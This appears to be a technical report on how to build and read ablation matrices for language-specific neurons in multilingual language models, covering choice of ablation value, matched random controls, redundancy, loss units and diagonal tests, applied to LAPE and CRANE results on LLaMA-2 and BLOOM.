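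Zeroing a set of French neurons could have this effect even though zero is an ordinary value for each of them, since they are mostly inactive on Hindi text. After the ablation, the model processes French words while thousands of neurons that are normally active on French are set to zero. That combination probably never occurred in training, and some of the rise in loss may come from the mismatch between the words and the activations.

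To estimate the effect, Li and Janson look for the constant value that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_a(x),\, M(x)\big)$$

$M_a(x)$ is the model's prediction with the component fixed at $a$, $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them. Every constant deletes all the information the component carried about the input, so any damage beyond the minimum must come from spoofing. The experiments tested attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, on sentences that the model has to complete with the correct one of two names. For the median component, the best constant did 11% of the damage that zeroing did and 33% of the damage that mean ablation did, which suggests that most of the damage from zeroing was shock.

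The proportion is probably smaller for neurons, because a neuron is often close to zero in normal use, while the output of a whole block is a long vector that hardly ever is. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested neurons using a matrix of the same form, with six tasks such as addition and science questions in place of languages. They selected neurons for each task by estimating how much each one contributed to the right answer, then measured accuracy on every task after disabling each set. When they replaced zeroing with mean ablation, the drops in accuracy correlated with the original ones at 0.80 to 0.86. The extra damage from disabling a task's own neurons rather than another task's correlated at 0.85 to 0.93. Both methods could still cause some of the same shock, but the pattern in the matrix didn't depend on zeroing.

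Other comparisons of zero and mean ablation disagree about which is harsher. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that zeroing was too aggressive, because a reduced model had to keep more of its components to perform well when the rest were set to zero than when they were set to their means. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* reports that zeroing was significantly less damaging than mean ablation in image classifiers, possibly because units in such classifiers are often at exactly zero anyway.

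Running the matrix with both methods is worthwhile, but it is a weak test for shock when the neurons are very selective. With seven languages, the invented neuron above would have an overall mean of about 0.29, so mean ablation would be almost the same as zeroing. Li and Janson's best constant is more informative if researchers search for it using text in all the languages. If they used only French text, they could arrive at a value of 2, which would preserve the evidence that the text is French. Another technique takes the replacement value from a nearly identical input that lacks only the property under study. This works for swapping two names in a sentence, but it is harder to apply to languages because a French sentence and its Hindi translation differ in almost every token.

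### Unequal sets and curves of damage

LAPE selects about seven times as many neurons for Spanish as for English in LLaMA-2 70B, so the two rows of the matrix show the effects of disabling very different numbers of neurons. The gap is wider in the 7-billion-parameter version, where Tang and colleagues' layer-by-layer counts add up to 95 neurons for English and 1,068 for Indonesian. In BLOOM, the totals are 445 and 2,823, even though English makes up a third of the training data and Indonesian just over 1%.

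Dividing each entry by the number of neurons doesn't solve the problem, because it assumes that every neuron adds the same amount of damage. Disabling the first hundred may do almost no damage, while disabling the next hundred does a great deal. Cutting every set in LLaMA-2 70B to its 836 most selective neurons, to match English, would make the sets the same size but discard 86% of the Spanish set. The remaining neurons could still differ in how often and how strongly they fire.

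Tang and colleagues varied the share of neurons that LAPE selects, normally 1%, from 0 to 10% and disabled the ones assigned to French at each setting. Perplexity on French rose sharply as the share increased. The effect on most other languages was fairly small, but perplexity on Spanish also got worse, which they take as a sign that the two languages are related. They report similar results when they disable the neurons assigned to other languages.

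However, this experiment changes both the number of neurons disabled and how specific they are to French. The share applies to the neurons for all seven languages combined, so at 1% the French set contains 6,082 neurons, or 0.27% of the model. Raising the share adds neurons with higher entropy to the French set, and these are more likely to fire on Spanish as well. The damage to Spanish could come from the added neurons being less specific to French, or from disabling more neurons.

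Researchers can separate the effect of selectivity from the effect of the number of neurons disabled by plotting two curves. For the first, they disable the French neurons in order of selectivity, starting with the lowest entropy. For the second, they disable random subsets of the original French set, at sizes such as 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000. Average selectivity stays the same along the second curve, so it shows the effect of number alone. If damage to Spanish appears only on the first curve, the less selective neurons cause it.

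Curves also let one compare rows at equal damage instead of at equal numbers of disabled neurons. Suppose that disabling 800 French neurons raises the loss by 0.50 nats on French and 0.02 on Spanish, and that disabling 5,000 raises the losses by 1.50 and 0.90. A matrix made with 800 neurons would suggest that French neurons are highly specific, while one made with 5,000 would suggest that French and Spanish share a good deal. To compare French fairly with Hindi, one could disable enough Hindi neurons to raise the loss on Hindi by 0.50 nats, then measure the damage to other languages.

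### Random controls

Disabling several thousand neurons may harm a model whichever ones they are. A random control applies the same ablation to neurons picked at random. Write $D_j(A)$ for the rise in loss on language $j$ after disabling a set $A$, so that $M(i,j) = D_j(S_i)$. If $R_i^1, \dots, R_i^B$ are $B$ random sets matched to $S_i$, the damage beyond what one would expect from the controls is

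$$M^*(i,j) = D_j(S_i) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} D_j(R_i^b)$$

The random sets should contain as many neurons as $S_i$, to rule out the possibility that losing any 6,082 neurons would have done the same harm. Tang and colleagues also disabled randomly selected neurons as a baseline, and the resulting matrix had no clear language-specific pattern. They don't describe matching these neurons to $S_i$ by layer or firing rate.

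Matching by layer means drawing as many random neurons from each layer as $S_i$ has there, which rules out an effect of location. Damage in an early layer passes through all the later ones, while damage in the last layer affects the output directly. LAPE neurons are very unevenly distributed between layers, so a control spread evenly over the model would mostly test other layers. In LLaMA-2 70B, 1,056 of the 6,082 French neurons are in the second of 80 layers, where a random draw from the whole model would put about 76. In BLOOM, 94% of the Indonesian neurons are in the last five of 30 layers.

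Matching control neurons to the selective neurons by firing rate ensures that both ablations silence a similar number of activations. A French neuron chosen by LAPE in LLaMA-2 70B fires on more than half of French tokens, which few neurons do. If 6,082 French neurons fire on 60% of French tokens, zeroing them silences about 3,650 activations per token, compared with about 910 for the same number of control neurons firing on 15%. The control would look harmless partly because it was the weaker intervention. Researchers should match the firing rate on the row's own language, French in this case, rather than the average over all languages. The matched neurons will fire often on French and usually on other languages too. If disabling them harms French as much as disabling the selective neurons does, selectivity was a poor guide to what the model needs for French.

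A control matched in this way can't also be a fair comparison for the off-diagonal entries. Its neurons fire on Hindi far more than the French neurons do, so disabling them will tend to damage Hindi more, which partly explains a small entry for Hindi in the French row. Firing rate also ignores how strongly a neuron fires. One could instead match the average size of what each neuron adds to the layer's output, which depends on both its activation and its outgoing weights.

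Control neurons should come from outside the set under test, as Li and Subramani require, and preferably from outside every language's set. This can leave few candidates. The second layer of LLaMA-2 70B has roughly 28,600 neurons, and the seven languages' sets have 6,884 members there, counting shared neurons more than once. Few of the remaining neurons may fire on half of French tokens. If exact matches run out, researchers can match neurons within ranges of firing rates and report how close the matches are.

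Repeating the draw with different random seeds rules out an unlucky control, such as one that happened to include a neuron the whole model depends on. In Verma and colleagues' zeroing experiments on Llama 3.2 1B, random controls changed perplexity by −5% to +6%. Disabling one set of English neurons lowered perplexity by 4%, while its control raised it by 4%. Differences that small are hard to interpret without a measure of the spread between draws. If the real set is no different from the controls, the chance that it does more damage than all of them is 1 in 21 with 20 draws and 1 in 6 with five. Twenty controls per row for a seven-language matrix take 980 measurements on top of the original 56, so researchers with limited computing power may prefer shorter test texts.

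A set of components can do much more damage than a random control without being specific to its task. Li and Subramani also tested sets of attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, with controls matched for number and type of component. With one of their two selection methods, disabling a task's own set reduced accuracy more than disabling its control, by an average of 56% of the intact model's accuracy. But disabling the sets chosen for other tasks did almost as much damage as disabling the task's own. The difference was 0.7 percentage points, compared with 29.4 for neurons. The sets shared many blocks, which seem necessary for every task.

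### Redundancy

A small diagonal entry may mean that the model doesn't use the disabled components, but it may also mean that other components made up for their absence. Several neurons can carry the same information, so later layers still receive it after one is disabled. An ablation also changes the inputs to the remaining components, though not their weights, and their response can offset part of the ablation's effect. *The Hydra Effect* calls this response self-repair.

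Quirke and colleagues' German detectors may be redundant, since disabling most of them one at a time had no noticeable effect. Li and Subramani similarly found that disabling a whole set of neurons their method had selected as important for a two-name task like Li and Janson's left accuracy unchanged. Other neurons may have taken over, but the selection could also have missed most of the relevant ones. Li and Subramani kept only neurons that ranked highly in at least half of the examples, and across tasks these typically made up about 4% of the important neurons in any one example. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because the model can assign much less probability to the right name and still choose it.

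Disabling components together is a direct test for redundancy. For two sets $A$ and $B$, the damage that appears only when both are missing is

$$I_j(A,B) = D_j(A \cup B) - D_j(A) - D_j(B)$$

Suppose disabling either of two French neurons raises the loss on French by 0.02 nats, and disabling both raises it by 0.60. The interaction is 0.56 nats, the increase beyond the sum of the two separate effects, as expected if each neuron can compensate for the loss of the other. Deng and colleagues found this pattern for pairs of French SAE features in some layers. The general disruption from disabling components can also grow faster than their number, so the same calculation on matched random pairs is a useful control. A curve of damage against set size gives similar evidence if it stays flat at first and then rises steeply, because the damage appears only after the spare components are disabled.

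To test for self-repair, researchers can run the ablated model a second time with all the later components held at their values from the intact run. If the loss on French rises much more in the second run, the later components had been compensating. If the loss stays low in both runs, and disabling larger sets of neurons doesn't raise it either, the model probably doesn't need those neurons for French.

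## Measuring the damage and judging the diagonal

After running the ablations, researchers have a perplexity for every pairing of a disabled set with a test language. To say that the French neurons matter more for French than for Hindi, they have to compare damage across the two languages, and the answer can change with the unit used to measure damage. They also need a rule for how large the diagonal entries must be. Papers differ on both, so the same numbers can support or undermine a claim of specificity depending on the conventions used.

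### Perplexity and loss

Suppose a model has these perplexities (the figures are invented):

| Neurons disabled | French text | Hindi text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 50 |
| French | 10 | 60 |
| Hindi | 6 | 80 |

Disabling the French neurons raises perplexity from 5 to 10 on French and from 50 to 60 on Hindi. Measured as an increase in loss, the damage is greater on French: ln(10/5) = 0.69 nats, compared with ln(60/50) = 0.18 nats on Hindi. The absolute increase in perplexity gives the opposite ranking, 5 on French and 10 on Hindi, because it doesn't account for Hindi's higher starting perplexity.

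The two units disagree because the languages start from different baselines. If $\mathrm{PPL}_j$ is the intact model's perplexity on language $j$, an entry of $M(i,j)$ nats corresponds to a rise in perplexity of

$$\Delta\mathrm{PPL}(i,j) = \mathrm{PPL}_j\,\big(e^{M(i,j)} - 1\big)$$

The same rise in loss therefore raises perplexity more where the baseline perplexity is high. In LLaMA-2 7B, an increase of 0.1 nats would add 0.4 to the Greek perplexity of 3.8 and 9.7 to the Swahili perplexity of 92. A heatmap of raw perplexity changes would tend to have a bright Swahili column whichever neurons researchers disabled.

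Loss is the better default because a given difference in loss means the same thing at every baseline. Adding 0.69 nats halves the geometric mean probability of the correct token, whether it was 1/5 or 1/50 before. Verma and colleagues report the ratio of perplexities, which is equivalent to a difference in loss. Ablating one set of Hindi neurons in Llama 3 8B multiplied perplexity on Hindi by 7.74, a rise of 2.05 nats. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* reports raw differences in perplexity, so comparing two entries in the same row also requires the baseline perplexity for each.

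### Tokens and sentences

Loss per token depends on how the tokenizer splits each language. Suppose an ablation raises the loss by 0.3 nats per token on French and 0.2 on Hindi, and the same sentence takes 25 tokens in French and 60 in Hindi. The loss on the whole sentence then rises by 7.5 nats in French and 12 in Hindi, so the ablation does more damage to the Hindi sentence even though the increase per token is smaller.

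If the test text for language $j$ has $N_j$ tokens in $K$ sentences, the damage per sentence is

$$M_{\text{sent}}(i,j) = \frac{N_j}{K}\,M(i,j)$$

*Apples to Apples?* (2026) tested how much the unit of loss matters, using 50 small models, each trained on one of ten languages with one of five vocabulary sizes. The training texts were translations of one another, so no language had an advantage in content. The rank correlation between a model's loss per token and the number of tokens in the test text was −0.93, so models that split the text into more tokens almost always appeared better. The correlation for loss per sentence was −0.19 and not statistically significant.

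The same thing happens in multilingual models. BLOOM was trained on little Russian, yet Russian had the lowest loss per token of the four languages tested. This is because, as with Greek in LLaMA-2, the tokenizer breaks Russian into small pieces that are easy to guess. Of the six metrics compared, only loss per sentence ranked the four languages in the order expected from the training data.

None of these experiments disabled any neurons, but the problem applies to ablation too. When a tokenizer splits a language's text into small pieces, many of the tokens are easy to guess even with the neurons disabled, which lowers the average damage.

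Dividing by characters or bytes instead of tokens creates a different bias. A Khmer character typically takes three bytes, while a Latin letter takes one. An ablation that did equal damage to a Khmer sentence and its English translation would usually look milder in Khmer, because the damage is divided by more bytes. *Apples to Apples?* found a rank correlation of −0.94 between the loss per byte and the number of bytes.

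Loss per sentence isn't neutral either. An untrained model that gives all $V$ tokens in its vocabulary the same probability has a loss per token of $\ln V$ in every language, but its loss per sentence is higher in languages whose sentences take more tokens. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) proves that no metric can simultaneously give its best score only to the true distribution, give identical predictions the same score under every tokenizer, and make all untrained models tie.

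Loss per token measures the damage to a typical prediction, while loss per sentence measures the damage to a given piece of content, so the right unit depends on the question. I would report both for a matrix, since this takes no extra work, and trust a row more if both lead to the same conclusion.

### Parallel and non-parallel text

Comparing damage per sentence only makes sense with parallel text, in which every language has the same sentences in translation. French and Hindi sentences from Wikipedia have no common content. Using the same number of tokens for each language, as in the test text of Tang and colleagues, doesn't fix this, because a language that the tokenizer splits into smaller pieces then has less text.

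Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026), in *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations*, argue that parallel text doesn't make languages comparable, because a model's loss depends on the wording as well as the meaning. They took English news sentences that each had four German versions, two ordinary translations and two that translators had reworded as much as possible. The loss on the English sentence fell between the losses on its German versions in 47% of cases with a separate model for each language, and in 51% with a multilingual model. In these cases, the choice of German version determines which language appears harder to predict.

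Averaging over the whole collection removed the problem as long as they left the four sets of translations unchanged. It came back when they put the easiest German version of each sentence in one set and the hardest in another. German then looked easier than English on the first set and harder on the second.

This test is rather extreme, since a test set would not contain the hardest translation of every sentence by chance. *Apples to Apples?* repeated it with ordinary translations only. English had a lower loss per sentence than German even when the German set contained only the easier translation of each sentence. Rankings were unstable with 100 sentences or fewer and stabilized at around 500. FLORES-200, the usual source of parallel text for ablation matrices, has about 2,000 sentences.

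The objection is also weaker for an ablation matrix than for a ranking of languages. Each entry compares two runs on the same text, so a German sentence with unusual wording raises the loss in both, and much of the effect cancels. Some of the effect may remain, because an ablation could do more damage to formal German than to plain German. Researchers can estimate how much this matters by resampling the sentences with replacement a few thousand times and checking how often the largest entry in a row changes.

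### Rules for the diagonal

A row is dominant if disabling a language's components harms that language more than any other:

$$M(i,i) > M(i,j) \quad \text{for every } j \neq i$$

A column is dominant if losing its own components harms a language more than losing any other language's components does:

$$M(i,i) > M(k,i) \quad \text{for every } k \neq i$$

Row dominance and column dominance can give opposite answers. In the invented matrix for French, Hindi and English near the start of this report, all three rows are dominant, even the indiscriminate Hindi row and the nearly flat English one. Only the Hindi column is dominant. The French column, for example, fails because its diagonal entry is 1.20 nats and another entry is 1.90.

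Row dominance depends on the unit, because it compares damage across languages. The French row in the table of perplexities above is dominant in nats but not in raw perplexity. Column dominance compares different ablations on the same text. Raw perplexity, loss per token and loss per sentence always rank those ablations in the same order, so column dominance is the same in all three. In the same table, French text has a perplexity of 10 with the French neurons disabled and 6 with the Hindi neurons disabled, while Hindi text has perplexities of 60 and 80 respectively. Disabling a language's own neurons therefore does more damage to its text in both cases, and this is true in any unit that preserves the order of the perplexities.

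Statisticians in other fields know the distinction well. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* explains that a change of scale can remove an interaction between two factors if the lines on their graph don't cross, but not if they do. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* makes a similar point about genes that raise a trait in one environment and lower it in another.

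Column dominance has its own weakness. Removing another language's set could damage a language more than removing its own, just because the other set is larger. Row dominance avoids this problem because every entry in a row comes from the same ablation. Ideally a language should pass both tests, because the usual ways of passing one by accident don't help it pass the other.

Mathematicians use a stricter definition of a diagonally dominant matrix. Each diagonal entry must be at least as large as all the other entries in its row put together, ignoring signs:

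$$|M(i,i)| \geq \sum_{j \neq i} |M(i,j)|$$

If all the entries are positive, a row passes this rule when at least half of its damage falls on the target language. In the invented matrix, the French row passes easily, with 1.20 on the target language against a total of 0.09 on the others. The Hindi row fails, with 2.10 against 3.70. The English row just passes, with 0.02 against 0.01 + 0.01, so even this rule can't distinguish a specific effect from a negligible one.

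The rule also gets harder to satisfy with every language added. If each off-diagonal entry is a fifth of the diagonal one, the row passes with up to five other languages and fails with six, although nothing about the neurons has changed. Mathematicians like the rule because a matrix that strictly satisfies it is always invertible, but that has no bearing on language models. For an ablation matrix, the rule is more useful as a description of how much damage falls on other languages than as a test.

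A ratio gives more information than a pass or a fail:

$$r_i = \frac{M(i,i)}{\max_{j \neq i} M(i,j)}$$

A ratio above 1 means that the row is dominant, if the largest off-diagonal entry is positive. The invented French row has a ratio of 20, and the Hindi row has a ratio of 1.1. The ratio is unstable when the denominator is close to zero, so it should be reported with the size of the diagonal entry.

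### GPT-4's scores for LLaMA-2 70B

Tang and colleagues mostly show their matrices as heatmaps of perplexity changes, but they also print one matrix in full. They translated a set of open-ended questions, excluding mathematics and coding, into six languages and had LLaMA-2 70B answer them with each language's LAPE neurons set to zero in turn. GPT-4 graded the answers on a scale from 1 to 10. The table shows how many points the average score fell, with the intact model's scores at the top.

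| Neurons disabled | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *None (score)* | *4.30* | *4.19* | *3.51* | *3.70* | *4.16* | *2.86* |
| Chinese | **1.84** | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| French | 0.61 | **1.69** | 1.22 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| Spanish | 0.79 | 1.62 | **1.50** | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| Vietnamese | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.02 | **0.96** | 0.57 | 0.12 |
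| Indonesian | 0.63 | 1.09 | 0.84 | 0.49 | **1.32** | 0.06 |
| Japanese | 1.09 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.79 | **1.02** |
| Random | 0.12 | −0.03 | 0.16 | 0.17 | −0.26 | −0.13 |

The first preprint and the revised version have the same scores for the intact model and the six language sets. Only the revised version includes the random row.

All six columns are dominant, meaning that each language loses the most points when its own neurons are disabled. The six sets are similar in size, from 4,980 neurons for Vietnamese to 6,154 for Spanish, so size probably doesn't explain this. The margin is smallest for French, which loses 1.69 points with the French neurons disabled and 1.62 with the Spanish ones.

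The rows are less clear:

| Neurons disabled | Own drop | Largest other drop | Sum of other drops | Own drop, relative | Largest other drop, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.84 | 0.63 (French) | 2.39 | 43% | 19% (Japanese) |
| French | 1.69 | 1.22 (Spanish) | 3.19 | 40% | 35% (Spanish) |
| Spanish | 1.50 | 1.62 (French) | 4.09 | 43% | 39% (French) |
| Vietnamese | 0.96 | 1.02 (Spanish) | 3.08 | 26% | 29% (Spanish) |
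| Indonesian | 1.32 | 1.09 (French) | 3.11 | 32% | 26% (French) |
| Japanese | 1.02 | 1.09 (Chinese) | 3.03 | 36% | 25% (Chinese) |

By absolute drop in score, only the Chinese, French and Indonesian rows are dominant. Disabling the Spanish neurons lowers the French score by more points than the Spanish score, and disabling the Japanese neurons lowers the Chinese score by more points than the Japanese score. Dividing each drop by the intact model's score in that language makes the Spanish and Japanese rows dominant too, leaving the Vietnamese row as the only exception.

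Relative drops seem fairer here because the intact scores differ so much. Japanese starts at 2.86 on a scale whose minimum is 1, so it can lose at most 1.86 points, while Chinese can lose 3.30. Dividing by these maximum losses instead of by the full score gives the same five dominant rows. Disabling the Japanese neurons causes 55% of the maximum loss for Japanese and 33% for Chinese.

However, the margins in several rows are too small to support a verdict either way. On absolute drops, the Spanish row fails by 0.12 points, the Japanese by 0.07 and the Vietnamese by 0.06, while the Indonesian row passes by 0.23. All four margins are smaller than the largest change from disabling random neurons, which moved scores by up to 0.26 in either direction. The scores in the six language rows are consistent with averages over 70 questions. If so, the Vietnamese and Japanese rows each fail by a total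 of five points across all the answers. Measuring the drops from the random row's scores instead of the intact model's would make the Japanese row dominant and leave the other row verdicts unchanged. The column verdicts don't depend on this choice, because every entry in a column has the same baseline.

No row satisfies the mathematicians' rule. The share of a row's total damage that falls on its own language ranges from 24% for Vietnamese to 43% for Chinese. An ablation that harmed all six languages equally would put 17% on each, so these neurons matter more for their own languages, but most of the damage in every row falls on other languages. By contrast, when Tang and colleagues measured perplexity after ablating the same kinds of neurons, they described the effects on other languages as negligible. One possible reason for the difference is that small errors accumulate in a long answer,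 since the model continues from its own mistakes.

GPT-4's scores also measure something broader than command of the language. In a separate experiment with the same model, Tang and colleagues found that it answered only 40% of Indonesian questions in Indonesian and 60% of Vietnamese questions in Vietnamese. Many of the scores in those columns are therefore for answers in another language, presumably English. Disabling the Indonesian neurons could affect how well the model understands an Indonesian question, but it may have less effect on an answer the model would have given in English anyway. This could weaken the diagonal entries for both languages.

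### CRANE and LangSpec-F1

CRANE, Le and Li's method, traces predictions back to individual neurons using layer-wise relevance propagation. This technique passes the score the model gives its output backward through the network, layer by layer. Each neuron receives a share that reflects its contribution to the layer above, and the shares in every layer add up to the same total. A neuron's relevance for a text is a summary of its shares over all the text's tokens.

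Le and Li then compare how a neuron's relevance varies across texts in each language. They use kurtosis, which is high when a few values lie far from the mean:

$$\mathrm{kurtosis}(R_n) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(R_n-\mu)^4\big]}{\sigma^4}$$

$R_n$ is the relevance of neuron $n$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are its mean and standard deviation over the texts in one language. The method normalises the values within each layer, then looks for neurons with high kurtosis in the target language and low kurtosis in the others.

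I find kurtosis an odd choice for a method that aims to find necessary neurons. A neuron with a relevance of 1 on half the Vietnamese texts and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible value. A neuron with a relevance of 1 on one text in a hundred and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of 98. CRANE therefore favours neurons that matter a great deal for a few texts over ones that matter steadily for the whole language. The neurons it favours might well respond to a topic. Le and Li acknowledge that kurtosis is one of several possible statistics and rely on the ablation to show whether the neurons matter.

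To summarise a row of the matrix in one number, they propose LangSpec-F1. Let $\Delta_\ell$ be the drop in accuracy on the target language $\ell$, with any improvement counted as zero, and let $S_\ell$ be the intact model's accuracy. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score is

$$P = \frac{\Delta_\ell}{\Delta_\ell + \max_{\ell' \neq \ell}\Delta_{\ell'}}, \qquad R = \frac{\Delta_\ell}{S_\ell}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

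$P$ (for precision) is the drop on the target language divided by the sum of that drop and the largest drop on any other language. It is above 0.5 exactly when the target language has the largest absolute drop in the row. $R$ (for recall) is the relative drop on the target language. For CRANE's Vietnamese neurons, $P$ is 0.1489 / (0.1489 + 0.1062) = 0.58 and $R$ is 0.1489 / 0.3722 = 0.40, which gives a score of 0.47.

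The multiple-choice experiment on LLaMA-2 7B uses exam questions on many subjects for English (MMLU) and Chinese (C-Eval), but reading comprehension questions for Vietnamese (from Belebele).

| Neurons disabled | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | LangSpec-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4579 | 0.3470 | 0.3722 | – |
| CRANE, English | 0.3483 | 0.2801 | 0.2811 | 0.3328 |
| CRANE, Chinese | 0.4366 | 0.3314 | 0.3344 | 0.0779 |
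| CRANE, Vietnamese | 0.3517 | 0.2816 | 0.2233 | 0.4747 |
| LAPE, English | 0.4576 | 0.3351 | 0.3711 | 0.0013 |
| LAPE, Chinese | 0.4589 | 0.3410 | 0.3778 | 0.0337 |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | 0.4553 | 0.3380 | 0.3833 | 0.0000 |
| Random, English | 0.4249 | 0.3180 | 0.3678 | 0.1270 |
| Random, Chinese | 0.4375 | 0.3165 | 0.3600 | 0.1531 |
| Random, Vietnamese | 0.4486 | 0.3269 | 0.3600 | 0.0603 |

Each random set has the same number of neurons as the set it serves as a control for. (The Chinese score for CRANE's English neurons is missing from the paper's main table, but appears in a later one.)

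The Vietnamese row is the most convincing. Ablating the Vietnamese set reduces Vietnamese accuracy by 40% in relative terms, compared with 23% for English and 19% for Chinese, and no other set damages Vietnamese as much.

Disabling the English neurons hurts English most when damage is measured as an absolute drop in accuracy, but not when it is measured as a relative drop. English loses 23.9% of its accuracy and Vietnamese loses 24.5%. Relative drops still overstate the damage to English compared with Vietnamese, because English starts 0.208 above chance and Vietnamese only 0.122. Disabling the English neurons removes 53% of the margin above chance for English, 69% for Chinese and 75% for Vietnamese, so by this measure the neurons matter least for English.

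The English column isn't much better. Disabling the English neurons lowers English accuracy by 0.110, and disabling the Vietnamese neurons lowers it by 0.106.

The Chinese neurons fail every test. Disabling them lowers Vietnamese accuracy more than twice as much as Chinese accuracy (0.038 against 0.016), and CRANE's other two sets both do more damage to Chinese. The matched random set lowers Chinese accuracy by 0.031, about twice as much as the Chinese neurons do, and its LangSpec-F1 is also about twice as high.

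With the Vietnamese neurons disabled, the model scores 0.2233 on the Vietnamese test, below the 0.25 expected from guessing. This doesn't mean it has learned to avoid the right answer, because Belebele has only 900 questions per language and guessing would produce a score this low about 3% of the time. A damaged model may also choose the same letter every time, in which case its score depends on how often that letter is correct. Schaeffer and Koyejo report that always choosing the first option on MMLU scores 0.2295. Once a model's accuracy has fallen to this level, it won't reflect further damage, so two sets of neurons could look equally important even if disabling one does much more harm.

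LangSpec-F1 can give a high score to this kind of collapse. Suppose an ablation reduced the model to guessing in all three languages. English accuracy would fall by 0.208 and Vietnamese by 0.122, giving English an $F_1$ of 0.53, which is higher than any score in the table. This happens because $R$ is high when the target language's drop is large, whatever happens in the other languages, while $P$ falls below 0.5 only if some other language loses more accuracy than the target. I would report $P$ and the size of the drop separately.

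The three columns also come from different tests. *Apples to Apples?* warns that scores on exam collections written for different languages are not comparable, because the questions aren't matched for difficulty. A row that compares English exam questions with Vietnamese reading comprehension could be dominant because damage to the model lowers scores more easily on one test than on the other. Using Belebele, which exists in 122 language variants, for all three columns would have avoided much of this problem.

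Disabling LAPE's neurons does less damage than disabling the random ones in all nine cells, even though it clearly raises perplexity in Tang and colleagues' experiments with the same model. The difference may be due to the tests. A multiple-choice question usually requires the model to choose a letter, which it might still manage even if it has trouble writing Vietnamese. So the result shows that LAPE's neurons aren't needed for these exams, but not that the model has no use for them.

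Le and Li also repeated the experiment with open-ended questions, and GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 10. They ran both the exams and the open-ended questions on the chat version of LLaMA-2 7B too, disabling the neurons they had found in the original model. The two tests on two versions give four matrices. Measured by absolute drops, the Vietnamese row is dominant in three of them, the English row in two and the Chinese row in one.

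The open-ended results for the original model are especially hard to interpret. Its Vietnamese answers scored only 1.93 before any ablation, so the score could fall by at most 0.93. Disabling the Vietnamese neurons lowered it by 0.21. The random sets also did a lot of damage. One lowered the English score by 1.13 points, compared with 1.59 for CRANE's English neurons. Another lowered the Chinese score by 0.94, slightly more than the 0.90 for CRANE's Chinese neurons. Le and Li treat the open-ended results only as supporting evidence because such scores vary a lot.

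The chat version gives stronger evidence of neurons specific to Vietnamese. Disabling the Vietnamese neurons lowered accuracy from 0.41 to 0.29 on the Vietnamese exam, but only from 0.47 to 0.44 on the English exam. Disabling the English neurons, however, lowered Vietnamese accuracy by 0.07 and English accuracy by only 0.03, so their apparent specificity to English in the original model had mostly disappeared after further training.

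### A permutation test

With several rows passing and others failing by small margins, it helps to test the matrix as a whole. One way is to ask whether the sets of neurons match their languages any better than they would if someone had shuffled the labels. Let $\pi$ be a way of assigning the $n$ sets to the $n$ languages, so that $\pi(j)$ is the set paired with language $j$. Then compute

$$T(\pi) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} M(\pi(j),\, j)$$

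for every possible assignment. The true assignment gives the sum of the diagonal. The p-value is the share of assignments, including the true one, with a sum at least as large. If the labels meant nothing, every assignment would be equally likely to give the largest sum.

Each sum includes exactly one entry from every row and every column. If one set contains more neurons and so adds 0.3 nats of damage in every language, every sum rises by 0.3 and the p-value stays the same. The same applies to a language in which every ablation does more damage, so the test is useful for matrices with uneven sets and different baselines.

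A three-language matrix has 3! = 6 possible assignments, so its p-value can't be lower than 1/6, or about 0.17, and no result can be significant at the usual 0.05 level. CRANE's exam results for the original model reach this minimum p-value. The absolute drops on the diagonal add up to 0.274, and the best of the other five assignments, which swaps the English and Chinese sets, gives 0.237. Four languages allow 24 assignments and a minimum p-value of 0.042.

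The sets can be assigned to Tang and colleagues' six languages in 720 ways. In every column of the table of GPT-4 scores, the diagonal entry is the largest, so moving any set to a different language can only lower the sum. The true assignment therefore has the highest sum, 8.33 points, compared with an average of 4.54 over all assignments, and the p-value is 1/720, or about 0.001. Relative drops would give the same p-value, because rescaling a column doesn't change which of its entries is largest.

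This is good evidence that LAPE's sets correspond to their languages in some way, but individual rows can still fail, as the Vietnamese row does on both absolute and relative drops. Of the 720 assignments, the one with the second-highest sum swaps the French and Spanish sets. Its sum is 7.98, only 0.35 below that of the true assignment. That difference depends on four scores, and judging by the random row, each could easily be off by 0.1 or 0.2.

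The test can also give a low p-value when no set is specific to a language, if the effects multiply instead of adding. For example, three sets might have strengths of 1, 2 and 3, and three languages sensitivities of 1, 2 and 3, with damage equal to strength times sensitivity. Each set then harms the three languages in the same proportions, so none is language-specific. But pairing sets and languages in order, from weakest with least sensitive to strongest with most sensitive, gives the largest sum, 1 + 4 + 9 = 14. If the labels happen to pair them this way, the matrix gets the lowest possible p-value. Taking logarithms of the entries first turns the products into sums, and all six assignments then tie. This works only if every entry is positive, so a matrix with values near zero needs sets matched for damage from the start.

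## What the matrices show for neurons

Most published neuron matrices use LAPE or a close variant, and most have a clear diagonal. English is the usual exception, since disabling the neurons identified as English-specific barely affects the model's English. A diagonal in perplexity does not reliably show how disabling neurons affects other kinds of performance. For example, disabling a set of neurons can make a model much worse at predicting Hindi text but hardly change its accuracy on a Hindi reasoning test.

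### The first matrices

Tang and colleagues measured perplexity on a million tokens of Wikipedia text per language. They tested seven languages in LLaMA-2 at three sizes (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) and six in BLOOM 7B, which had no Japanese in its training data. In the smallest LLaMA-2, they compared four ways of choosing which 1% of neurons or weights to disable. Only LAPE produced a clear diagonal. With LAVE, the variant based on mean activations, disabling the Indonesian neurons also damaged the model's Spanish. Neither parameter variation nor random selection gave a clear pattern.

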